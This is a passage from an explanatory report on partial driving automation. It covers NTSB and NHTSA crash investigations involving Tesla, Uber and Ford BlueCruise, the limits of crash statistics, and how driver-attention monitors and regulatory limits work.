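The automation would then have to cut the risk of a crash at every moment by about a fifth to cancel out the extra distraction. The threefold risk is an assumption, and the true figure could be much lower or higher because side tasks vary from sipping coffee to reading a message.

Insurance claims cover far more driving than any filmed study, and they show clear benefits for systems that intervene only in an emergency, such as automatic braking. But IIHS reported in 2020 that neither field tests nor an analysis of insurance claims had found a similar benefit from adding lane centring to adaptive cruise control, which controls only speed and following distance. In 2024 Reagan and colleagues still considered it unclear whether partial automation made drivers safer.

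The lack of a visible benefit in insurance claims is weak evidence that partial automation has none. An insurer may know that a car has the system without knowing whether it was on during a crash. The 29 Volvo drivers used Pilot Assist for about 23% of their motorway time, and motorways account for about a third of the miles driven in the United States. If that pattern were typical, the system would be on for less than 8% of all driving. Even if it halved crashes during that time, total crashes would fall by only about 4%, which would be hard to detect in claims, as would an equally large harm. Either effect may become easier to detect with heavier use. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes owners who now rarely drive manually.

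Official crash reports record whether automation was in use, but they have gaps. The National Transportation Safety Board found that manufacturers differ in how many incidents they report and where they get their information. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concludes that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's data are probably not comprehensive. A manufacturer whose cars send detailed data after every crash may look more dangerous than one that learns of crashes from the news.

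### The manufacturers' own figures

Tesla says its records show a large safety benefit from FSD. According to a letter from US lawmakers, published by Senator Markey's office, Tesla's chief financial officer reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person, the chair of its board repeated this to shareholders, and Musk displayed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". The lawmakers object that these figures appear to rest on methods that systematically inflate FSD's advantage. They also worry that misleading statistics encourage drivers to rely on FSD too much.

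The mix of roads alone can make partial automation look much safer than it is. Motorways have the lowest rate of fatal crashes of any kind of road, and drivers tend to use partial automation there. Suppose, using invented figures, that cars have one crash per million miles on motorways and three on other roads, whether or not automation is on. If drivers do 90% of their automated miles on motorways but only 30% of their manual miles, there will be 1.2 crashes per million automated miles and 2.4 per million manual miles. Automation would appear to halve the crash rate even though it had no effect. A fair comparison would also have to match the age of the cars, the drivers, the weather and the definition of a crash. It would have to count crashes that happen just after a driver takes over from a failing system as automated, since they could otherwise be recorded as manual.

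Even a fair comparison would measure the car and its driver together. Suppose a car left to itself would crash ten times in a million miles, and attentive drivers prevent nine of those crashes. The manufacturer can truthfully report one crash per million miles. If it then allows texting, and drivers who text prevent only five crashes, the rate rises to five per million miles. Musk promised to consult the statistics before allowing drivers to text, but those statistics came from drivers who were supposed to be watching, so they cannot show how safe the car would be once drivers were allowed to stop watching.

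## Crash investigations of partial automation

Crash investigators can sometimes separate the driver's performance from the automation's, because the car's records may show what each did just before impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does the most detailed work of this kind in the United States. It determines a probable cause for each crash it investigates and recommends changes, but it cannot compel anyone to make them. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can order a recall.

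### Four Tesla crashes

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on drove into the side of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Neither he nor the car braked, although NHTSA estimated that the lorry should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds. Autopilot monitored the driver's attention by measuring the force of his hands on the wheel. It was on for 37 minutes of the trip and, according to the NTSB, detected that force for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to the Tesla driver's inattention, which it said resulted from overreliance on the automation.

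In January 2018 another Model S hit a fire engine parked on a motorway in Culver City, California, at about 31 mph. The vehicle ahead had changed lanes a few seconds earlier, and the Tesla had sped up into the gap. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB again found inattention and overreliance, and it also blamed Autopilot's design for letting the driver disengage from driving.

Two months later, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and towards a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The crash killed the driver, who had been playing a game on his phone. The NTSB included both Autopilot's steering error and the driver's distraction in the probable cause.

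The crash at Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019 was much like the one at Williston. The driver of a Model 3 died when the car hit a lorry crossing its path. He had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds earlier, and for most of that time the car detected no hands on the wheel. Ten seconds is far too short for the gradual decline in attention that Mackworth measured. The driver may have turned his attention to something else as soon as the car took over the steering, or expected the car to brake.

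Investigators had direct evidence of what was distracting the driver only in the Mountain View crash. In the other three cases, the NTSB inferred disengagement largely from the driver's failure to react to an obvious hazard in time. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because nearly all the drivers who crashed on the Volvo test track had their eyes on the road.

### The test operator in Tempe

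On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The vehicle was testing software that Uber hoped would eventually drive without human help. Unlike the Tesla drivers, who were owners using their own cars, the operator at the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, had the job of watching the car and intervening if the software went wrong.

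The NTSB found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept changing its classification of her, never identified her as a pedestrian and failed to predict her path. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up roughly one second before the car hit Herzberg.

The operator's phone was streaming a television talent show, and the NTSB concluded that the phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB also faulted Uber for poor oversight of its operators. Uber had a camera pointed at them but rarely reviewed the footage, and it had recently cut the crew of each test vehicle from two people to one.

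In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Her lawyers said that she had only been listening to the show and was looking at work messages on a second phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, so no jury had to decide which phone she had been looking at. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

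Vasquez looked down from the road even though she was paid to watch it, sat in front of a camera and faced prosecution if she failed. Uber had removed the second crew member, so nobody else was there to notice.

### NHTSA's review of Autopilot crashes

NHTSA had begun investigating Autopilot in 2021 because Teslas kept hitting parked emergency vehicles. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had collected 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside about half of them, for example because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or there was too little information. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

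- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road where the surface was slippery.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

NHTSA found 59 crashes in which the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds before impact, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. The average takeover time in experiments was 2.72 seconds, so many of these drivers would have had enough time to act if they had been watching and had realised that the car would not respond.

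The 59 crashes can't be expressed as a share of all Autopilot crashes, because NHTSA could not judge visibility in every case, but they show that Williston was not an isolated case. NHTSA found 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how freely they could use it. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen their warnings, and NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked.

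### Two fatal crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise is partial automation that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze, and the car gives a warning if the driver looks away for several seconds. Both the restriction to suitable roads and the eye tracking are safeguards that the early Teslas lacked.

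In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Both crashes happened at night, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact. The NTSB published its findings in March 2026.

On 24 February, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford in San Antonio, on his way home to Houston. He was going about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone and following directions on the car's screen to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in the middle lane. The road was straight and lit, and he had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds before he hit it, killing its driver. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

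The NTSB estimated that the driver had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. This total includes about four seconds of glances at the screen just before impact and two earlier looks away, each lasting at least five seconds and possibly eight. The earlier looks triggered alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Because the alert comes at the end of a look, the first look must have begun at least 34 seconds before impact, so the total covers slightly more than 30 seconds.

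When the second alert sounded, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and the driver had eight seconds left, more than many takeover experiments allow. But the car was reacting to his gaze and had not detected the Honda, so the alert, unlike a takeover request, meant only that he should look up. He apparently looked up for a moment and then returned to the screen.

A little earlier, another motorist driving without automation had avoided the Honda with a quick lane change. The NTSB took this as support for its view that an attentive driver could have reacted in time.

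At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March in Philadelphia, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. Both of the other drivers died, one while standing on the road and the other while getting out of his car.

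The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. A blood test also found cannabis. The car's monitoring system recorded her as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds, but a picture taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators tested someone in the same position with a phone, the system classified looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen.

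The driver was not talking or texting, according to her phone records, but investigators could not examine the phone itself. The NTSB therefore describes her phone use only as likely. She may instead have been looking past the phone but too drunk to react.

Because of the bend in the road, the Ford's driver could see the Elantra for at most about five seconds at 71 mph, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. A car just ahead of the Ford may have blocked part of that view. It swerved around the stationary vehicles, and its driver then lost control and hit the barriers, although police reported no sign that she was distracted or impaired. The claim that an attentive driver could have avoided the collision is therefore weaker here than in San Antonio, and the NTSB makes it only for a driver keeping to the speed limit.

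### Why the Fords did not brake

BlueCruise's speed control is designed not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. At that speed the sensors must identify an obstacle from far away, where they can easily mistake a sign or a bridge support for a car. Ford told the NTSB that it wanted to avoid false alarms and unnecessary sudden braking, which can itself cause a crash. The owner's manual warned that the system was not meant to avoid collisions, but did not specifically mention this limit.

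Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, remained on in both cars. It brakes only when the camera and radar data together indicate with high confidence that a hazard is real. Ford said it did not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at night and at motorway speed.

The Philadelphia car recorded what its sensors detected in the last two seconds before impact. The sensors first tracked a moving vehicle, probably the one that had swerved, and then detected nothing ahead for more than a second. They detected a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, but with a confidence of 0, and emergency braking requires a confidence of 5. The system requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds. Even a warning 0.4 seconds before impact would have come too late for a driver to react.

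So Ford knew that its cars might not stop for a stationary vehicle at this speed, and it relied on the driver to notice one without a warning. This is an unannounced failure even though no part was broken. The car model had done well in safety ratings, but the tests with a stationary car ahead went no faster than about 50 mph.

A federal standard due to apply to most new cars from September 2029 will shift some of this burden from the driver to the car. It will require cars to stop for a stationary vehicle from up to 62 mph, by day and by night, and to brake at least somewhat from up to about 90 mph. The NTSB estimated that a car traveling at 74 mph would still hit the vehicle ahead if it began braking at the same distance as a car that just manages to stop from 62 mph. However, it would hit at about 39 mph, and the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from 76% to less than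 1%.

### Driver, manufacturer and regulator

The NTSB criticised several parties, but its formal statements of probable cause include only some of the failings it found. The table separates these statements from its other criticisms.

| Failing | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Driver distracted and relying too much on BlueCruise | Probable cause | Probable cause |
| Driver impaired | No signs found | Probable cause |
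| Driver speeding | Slightly, not named as a cause | Contributing cause |
| Car unable to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle | Contributing cause | Described, not named as a cause |
| Ford's speed controls too permissive | Criticised | Contributing cause |
| Ford's attention monitoring too weak | Criticised | Criticised |
| Federal rules missing | Criticised | Criticised |

Drivers could use BlueCruise without Ford's system that reads speed limits and adjusts the cruising speed to them. Even with that system on, they could choose to exceed the limit by 20 mph. In the mode that requires hands on the wheel, BlueCruise worked at up to 113 mph, well beyond the speeds at which emergency braking could be expected to help. Drivers could also switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, although neither of these two drivers had done so.

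The board criticized the attention monitoring because a very brief glance at the road could restart its timer and because the system could count looking at a phone as looking at the road. The board asked Ford to correct both faults in new cars.

The NTSB had older complaints about the federal government. The United States has no performance standard for attention monitoring, no guidelines for designing partial automation and no rule requiring cars to record what their automation was doing before a crash. The NTSB had called for such records in 2017, after the Williston crash. NHTSA had also missed Congress's November 2024 deadline for a rule requiring new cars to have technology to prevent drunk driving.

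Ford's spokesperson Amy Mast, quoted by ArcaMax, replied that Ford would seriously consider the recommendations. She also said that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was "a key factor in these incidents". The lack of defects doesn't answer the board's main complaint, which was about BlueCruise's design. The statement about alcohol is misleading about the San Antonio crash, where police found no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver. The driver of the stationary Honda had been drinking heavily. Shepardson reported a more accurate version, in which Ford said that the Mach-E driver was impaired in one of the two crashes.

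### Investigations up to late 2026

AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* notes that NHTSA has its own investigation of BlueCruise. NHTSA has also opened several into Tesla's FSD. One, from October 2024, covers crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, and whether the system can detect when its cameras' view is too degraded. That ability affects *a*, the share of dangerous failures that a system announces. Another, from October 2025, covers cars that ran red lights or drove into the wrong lane.

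On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 struck a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Driver assistance was reportedly on, and NHTSA began a special investigation. The agency had opened nearly 50 such investigations into Tesla crashes since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

*NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, July 2026) apparently concerns the same collision. If it does, the case provides little evidence about inattention, because a driver who overrides the system is already acting on the controls. Early reports that a system was "on" can therefore lead readers to assume the wrong kind of human error.

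The same caution applies to two reports from the autumn. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash on Route 55 that killed Phillip Eastman. Tesla's data listed driver assistance as engaged, but the published record was redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026), published in November, describes three more crashes found in similarly redacted federal records. Under NHTSA's reporting order, a crash is reportable if the system was in use at any time in the preceding 30 seconds, so a driver could have switched it off, retaken control and made an ordinary mistake before the crash.

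### Crashes that go unreported

Since July 2021, a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration order has required manufacturers to report crashes involving partial automation if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or the crash involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. The NTSB counted nine manufacturers with fewer than ten each.

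Tesla's cars may crash more often with the automation on, and their owners may use it more. But Tesla also hears about more crashes because its cars transmit data automatically. These data were the source for 83% of its reports. Ford's data programmes were not designed to detect crashes and did not transmit whether an airbag had inflated. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called about it.

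Reported crash counts can differ greatly just because manufacturers learn of different shares of their crashes. Suppose that two manufacturers each have 1,000 reportable crashes, and that one learns of 80% of them and the other of 4%. The first will report 800 and the second 40, so the first will look 20 times as dangerous. More than half of the 2023 models from nine large manufacturers other than Tesla could keep themselves centred in a lane. It is hard to believe that so many cars had as few reportable crashes as their manufacturers reported.

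Even Tesla's crash count is incomplete. NHTSA noted in its 2024 analysis that Tesla mostly receives data from crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and that airbags inflate in only about 18% of crashes reported to police. A car also can't send data if it has no mobile signal or the crash destroys its antenna.

Even with better crash counts, calculating a crash rate would require knowing how many miles cars drive with automation on. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report this mileage. In 2026 the NTSB closed the recommendation and classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable.

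### Why crashes give no rate

Crash investigators can establish that a particular failure gave the driver no warning, that the hazard was visible and that the driver did nothing. Such failures also recur. Teslas hit lorries crossing their path at Williston and Delray Beach, and the cars in Culver City, San Antonio and Philadelphia all drove into stationary vehicles. A manufacturer can no longer treat these failures as unforeseeable.

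Investigators never see the failures that drivers caught, so they can't estimate *w*, the chance that the overseer catches an unannounced failure, from crash files alone. The same 100 crash files could result from 200 unannounced failures if drivers caught half of them (*w* = 0.5), or from 10,000 if drivers caught 99% (*w* = 0.99).

The probable cause in every NTSB investigation of partial automation has included inattention or distraction resulting from overreliance, but this is limited evidence of how common inattention is among drivers. When a car misses an obvious hazard, an attentive driver will usually avoid the crash, so most of the resulting crashes will involve inattentive drivers even if they are a small minority on the road. The NTSB also chooses its cases, and it has little reason to choose a minor collision or one that a driver narrowly prevented.

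Researchers have to compare groups of cars to find out whether partial automation makes crashes more or less common. In a 2024 study that the NTSB cites, IIHS compared Nissan and BMW models that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only warnings and emergency braking. After adjusting for differences such as headlight quality, it found no lower crash rate in the cars with partial automation. The study covered models from 2013 to 2019 and, like the insurance analyses, compared cars by their equipment, whether or not the system was on.

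## Devices that measure a driver's attention and the limits they enforce

A car's software uses physical measurements, such as force on the steering wheel or the direction of the driver's gaze, to infer whether the driver is paying attention. The inference can be badly wrong. The driver in the San Antonio crash spent four of the last five seconds before it looking at a screen. According to the NTSB, the Ford's software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

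### Force on the steering wheel

A torque sensor measures the twisting force on the steering wheel. Hands produce small, irregular forces, so when the sensor detects none for a while, the software treats the driver as having let go. In the BlueCruise mode that requires hands on the wheel, the first reminder appears after 15 seconds without detected force.

The sensor can miss a driver who is holding the wheel lightly on a straight road, because the driver may not twist it hard enough to register. In the month-long Tesla study by Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, drivers received 3,858 attention warnings, about one for every three miles on Autopilot, and had at least one hand on the wheel for about half of them. A knee or a weight attached to the rim can also register as a hand. Some manufacturers fit a touch-sensitive rim, which detects a light grip but not where the driver is looking.

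The NTSB asked six manufacturers that relied on torque alone to find a more effective method, and rates the response of five as acceptable so far. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) publishes safety ratings of new cars. Under its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), a system that uses only torque earns no points for checking that the driver's hands are on the wheel.

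### Direction of gaze

A gaze camera films the driver's face, usually from the steering column or near the mirror. Software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing and assigns the gaze to a zone. Ford's system counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is on the windscreen. Its other zones include the side windows, the instrument panel, the central screen and the footwells.

Euro NCAP's testers distinguish "owl" movements, in which the head turns with the eyes, from "lizard" movements, in which the eyes move and the head stays almost still. A camera that loses track of the eyes, as can happen when the driver wears dark glasses, can still detect owl movements but will miss lizard movements. To earn points under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), a camera must work through lenses that pass more than 70% of the light it uses. If the lenses pass less than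 15%, the car may stop monitoring as long as it alerts the driver within ten seconds. The same exception covers hats, a long fringe over the eyes and a hand at the top of the wheel.

The direction a driver is looking does not establish what they are looking at, as the test with a phone after the Philadelphia crash showed. Euro NCAP now gives points for detecting phones held near the top of the wheel and in front of the windscreen, but its windscreen test leaves out the central area straight ahead. A car could therefore earn full marks and still miss a phone held there.

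A single picture can also be ambiguous. Two seconds before the San Antonio impact, the camera photographed the driver with one eye apparently closed and the other partly open. He might have been dozing, but looking down also lowers the eyelids, and according to the gaze record he was looking at the central screen at that moment.

Ford did not design its camera to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate feature infers drowsiness from irregular steering, so it works only when the driver is steering, not when automation has taken over the steering and made the drive monotonous. Euro NCAP offers points to cars that recognise microsleeps of one to two seconds and sleep, which it defines as eyes closed for at least three seconds.

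No camera in current use can detect that a driver's mind has wandered while their eyes remain on the road. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for partial automation, acknowledges that driver-monitoring systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". This limitation matters because nearly all the drivers who hit the obstacle on the Volvo test track were looking ahead.

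### The limits in force

Regulators and rating organisations set different limits for different purposes. UN Regulation 171 is a condition for approving a car's partial automation in countries that apply it. The European Union separately requires a distraction warning whether or not automation is on, and the European Commission's Regulation 2023/2590 sets how long a driver can look away before the warning. According to the NTSB, the requirement has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. Euro NCAP and IIHS only award ratings. In the United States, NHTSA's 2013 guideline is voluntary advice on designing built-in devices. It limits how long a task on the screen should take a driver's eyes off the road, but does not require a warning.

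| Rule | One long look away | Repeated short looks |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Warning within 5 seconds | Manufacturer must address them, but no number |
| EU distraction warning | 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h | No total |
| Euro NCAP, ordinary driving | 3 to 4 seconds | 10 seconds in total within 30, or another method |
| Euro NCAP, partial automation | A 3-second limit may rise to 4.5 seconds in undemanding conditions | As for ordinary driving |
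| US guideline for in-car devices | 2 seconds | 12 seconds in total for one task |
| IIHS safeguard ratings | Two kinds of alert within 15 seconds, then a third kind or slowing within 20 | No total |

The table gives the latest times for the car to react. If a driver keeps looking away, UN Regulation 171 requires the car to give a stronger warning within 8 seconds and an instruction to take control within 13, and to begin an automatic stop within 18. A car at 110 km/h travels 550 metres in those 18 seconds. The regulation also requires a reminder after the driver's hands have been off the wheel for five seconds, or ten if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road. These rules come from the regulation's original version, in which UNECE left the clauses on hands-free driving blank.

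How long a driver must look back at the road before the count restarts can matter as much as the limit. UNECE requires at least 0.2 seconds, and longer where the situation demands it. Euro NCAP lets manufacturers choose and declare their own reset time, and under its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), laboratories test each car against its declared method. The NTSB describes Euro NCAP's ten-second count as restarting after two seconds of looking ahead, but that figure appears in neither the version of *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* the NTSB cites (2025) nor the current one.

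The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) evaluates the whole set of safeguards, including whether the car detects a driver holding a phone-like object and whether a weight on the wheel can fool the system. Its first ratings, published in 2024, were poor for 11 of 14 systems and good for none.

### A buffer that drains and refills

Kircher and Ahlström, who later proposed the theory of minimum required attention, developed an algorithm called AttenD that takes account of both long looks and repeated short ones. It gives the driver a buffer of two seconds. The buffer drains by one second for every second the driver looks away from the road. When the driver looks back, nothing happens for 0.1 seconds, which allows for the eyes to refocus, and then the buffer refills at the same rate:

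after a look away: buffer = old buffer − time away (but never below 0)

after a look at the road: buffer = old buffer + time on road − 0.1 (but never above 2)

The driver counts as distracted when the buffer is empty. A driver who looks down for 1.5 seconds, up at the road for half a second and down again has only 0.9 seconds left before a warning, because half a second is too short to refill the buffer. Looks at the mirrors or the speedometer don't drain the buffer for the first second, since a driver needs them.

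### The last five seconds at San Antonio

The Ford's recorder stored the driver's gaze five times a second. It shows three looks at the central screen, lasting 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, each followed by a look at the road, lasting 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. (One passage of the NTSB's report puts the total time on the road at 0.4 seconds, but the separate looks add up to 1.0.)

The table applies three rules to this record. The NTSB did not make this calculation. It assumes that every count was reset five seconds before impact, with the AttenD buffer full. Each number is the value at the end of the look.

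| Seconds before impact | Gaze | Ford's timer (limit 5) | Total time away (limit 10) | AttenD buffer (limit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

Ford's timer never passed 1.6 seconds, because a single 0.2-second forward reading was enough to restart it. The total reached four seconds, well short of ten. Each look was shorter than the American guideline's two seconds. AttenD's buffer would have run out during the second look at the screen, 2.3 seconds before impact.

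A warning at that point would probably have come too late. In a simulator experiment that the NTSB cites, Horrey and Wickens (2007) found that drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard after short looks inside the car, and 2 seconds after looks longer than 1.6 seconds. At about 75 mph, the San Antonio driver would have had less than a second left to steer or brake.

The two earlier looks that triggered Ford's alerts matter more, although the record of them is incomplete. Each lasted at least five seconds before its alert. The second alert came eight seconds before impact, so that look must have begun at least 13 seconds before impact, and AttenD's buffer would have been empty no later than 11 seconds before impact. The Honda had come into view about a second before that. If the driver was looking at the central screen, Euro NCAP's three-second limit would have triggered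 a warning no later than ten seconds before impact.

The effect of the ten-second total depends on the reset. Without one, the two long looks alone would have brought the total to ten seconds by the time of Ford's second alert, and it would have stayed at or above ten until the crash. With a two-second reset, the driver could have cleared the first look from the count by watching the road for two seconds before the second look, but nobody knows whether he did.

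The same arithmetic gives the largest share of time for which a driver could look away indefinitely without triggering a warning.

| Rule | Largest share of time looking away |
|---|---|
| Ford's timer: 5 seconds, reset by 0.2 | 96% |
| 10 seconds in total, reset by 2, with no look longer than 3 | 79% |
| AttenD | 49% |
| 10 seconds in any 30, no reset | 33% |

The second row assumes that 0.2 seconds of looking ahead ends a single long look away. Ford's figures match the most lenient times in UN Regulation 171, but the regulation also requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short looks away, for example by making the driver look back at the road for longer.

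Experiments support requiring a longer look at the road before a reset. Wolfe and colleagues (2019) found that younger people needed to see a road scene for about a quarter of a second to spot an obvious hazard with 80% accuracy, and older people needed almost half a second. Half of those scenes contained a hazard, but when Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in only 1% of scenes, people given a brief view missed 57% of the hazards. A driver on an empty motorway at night expects a stopped car even less often, so a look of 0.2 seconds is poor evidence that the driver has checked the road.

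### What drivers do after an alert

Drivers usually comply with an alert, at least for a moment. Several minutes before the San Antonio crash, the driver twice received a reminder to hold the wheel, and each time the sensor detected his hands within two seconds. He also apparently looked up after both gaze alerts. The Philadelphia driver received a gaze alert 26 seconds before her crash. None of the three gaze alerts led to lasting attention, but crash investigations leave out the alerts that worked.

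*A Gaze-Based Driver Distraction Warning System and Its Effect on Visual Behavior* (Ahlström, Kircher and Kircher, 2013) reports a test of AttenD on ordinary roads. Seven people each drove an average of about 4,350 km in a car that vibrated the seat when AttenD's buffer ran out. The warnings did not change the overall share of time drivers spent looking at the road ahead. Around a warning, drivers looked less often at the mirrors and the centre console, and tended to look back at the road sooner. These effects were small, the group was very small, and the cars had no partial automation to encourage longer looks away.

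Over weeks, drivers can also learn the timing of the alerts, as those in the Tesla study did. Shorter lapses are an improvement, but a driver who waits for the first reminder before looking up is still unprotected if the system fails without warning before the reminder comes.

More insistent reminders did not prevent distraction in the 2025 Volvo study by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues. The NTSB takes that study as evidence that newer systems, which steer for longer without interruption, lead drivers to do considerably more side tasks than older ones from the same manufacturer do. Better reminders may therefore offset only part of the inattention that better steering encourages.

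One alternative is to leave the driver some of the steering. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), whose work the NTSB cites, found that drivers stayed more engaged when the system let them share the steering easily and centered the car less precisely in its lane. The driver can feel that the car needs steering. This requires hands on the wheel, so it can't be used in hands-free systems such as the one in the two Ford crashes.

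In April 2026 the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require attention monitoring in every new car capable of partial automation. The equipment would have to warn drivers when short looks away from the road add up, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road behind it, and alert drivers soon enough to keep looks away short. NHTSA had presented the first results of its own research on such equipment in November 2025.

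### Locking the driver out

UN Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to lock a driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip, at least when prolonged inattention has made the car begin an automatic stop more than once. Euro NCAP awards bonus points for a much lower threshold, locking the driver out after three distractions within 30 minutes.

Lockouts might work by deterring drivers from misusing the system or by taking it away from those who do. The Tesla study offers little support for deterrence. The driver who was locked out 12 times did not learn to avoid lockouts. The other drivers might have behaved worse without the threat of a lockout, but the study had no comparison group without lockouts.

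Locking a driver out of the system ends the misuse of automation on that trip, but the same driver then has to steer. The road becomes safer if the driver puts the phone down, but if not, the car has lost the automatic steering that was keeping it in its lane while the driver looked away. A lockout also has no effect on a driver who looks up just often enough to avoid it, as the San Antonio driver did.

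### False alarms and annoyance

Even an accurate device can produce many false alarms if most drivers are attentive most of the time. Suppose a device checks a driver every ten seconds, and the driver is distracted in 2% of these intervals. The device detects 95% of the distracted intervals and gives a false alarm in 2% of the others. In 1,000 intervals, or just under three hours, it would issue 19 correct warnings and about 20 false ones, which would give the driver a good reason to stop taking them seriously.

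Drivers may also object to correct warnings that seem pointless, such as one for checking a mirror before changing lanes. A manufacturer could raise the limits to reduce complaints, but the device would then miss more real distraction. Euro NCAP's rules contain several compromises between these aims:

- A distraction warning is unnecessary for looks at the mirrors or instruments, where the car can respond by making its collision warning or automatic braking more sensitive.
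- After a driver acknowledges the first warning, the car may suppress later distraction warnings until the next journey, as long as it continues to intervene in other ways.
- During partial automation, the car may wait longer before warning in easy conditions, but must keep the ordinary limits in at least one kind of demanding situation.

When the driver is distracted, the more sensitive setting must trigger the collision warning or the braking at least 0.2 seconds earlier. At 110 km/h, this gives about six metres of extra distance. A driver never notices the setting unless a collision is near, so it causes little annoyance. However, it helps only with hazards the car has detected, so it would not have helped the San Antonio driver, whose car never detected the Honda.

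Euro NCAP says it is putting more weight on reliability and user acceptance. Its testers drive each car on public roads and record every irrelevant warning, and Euro NCAP may withhold the points for driver monitoring if these warnings are a serious problem. Drivers can switch the monitoring off in ordinary driving, but this must take more than a single button press. Switching on the automation must switch the monitoring back on.

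### Cameras pointed at the driver

A camera that films a driver's face on every trip could reveal much more than attention, including who was in the car and when. An employer, an insurer or the police might want the recordings. EU Regulation 2019/2144 therefore bars distraction-warning systems from continuously recording or keeping data beyond what they need to work, and from making the data available to third parties. The systems must delete the data immediately after processing. UNECE requires manufacturers to tell drivers how to manage their privacy.

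Ford's arrangements in the United States were looser. Drivers had to agree to share data before they could first use BlueCruise, but owners could later withdraw that consent and keep using it. Ford received a message from some randomly selected cars whenever the monitoring system changed its assessment of the driver, including whether the driver's eyes were on the road. The gaze record and photograph stayed in the car, and the car saved them only after a trigger such as a crash or hard braking.

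Strict deletion of monitoring data would protect drivers' privacy but could hide why a monitoring system failed. The NTSB wants cars to keep a record of alerts and faults, which is less intrusive than video. A few seconds of data on which zone the driver was looking at, without any images, would be enough to reproduce the San Antonio calculation, but in Philadelphia such data would have been misleading without the photograph.

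## Laws that let a driver stop watching

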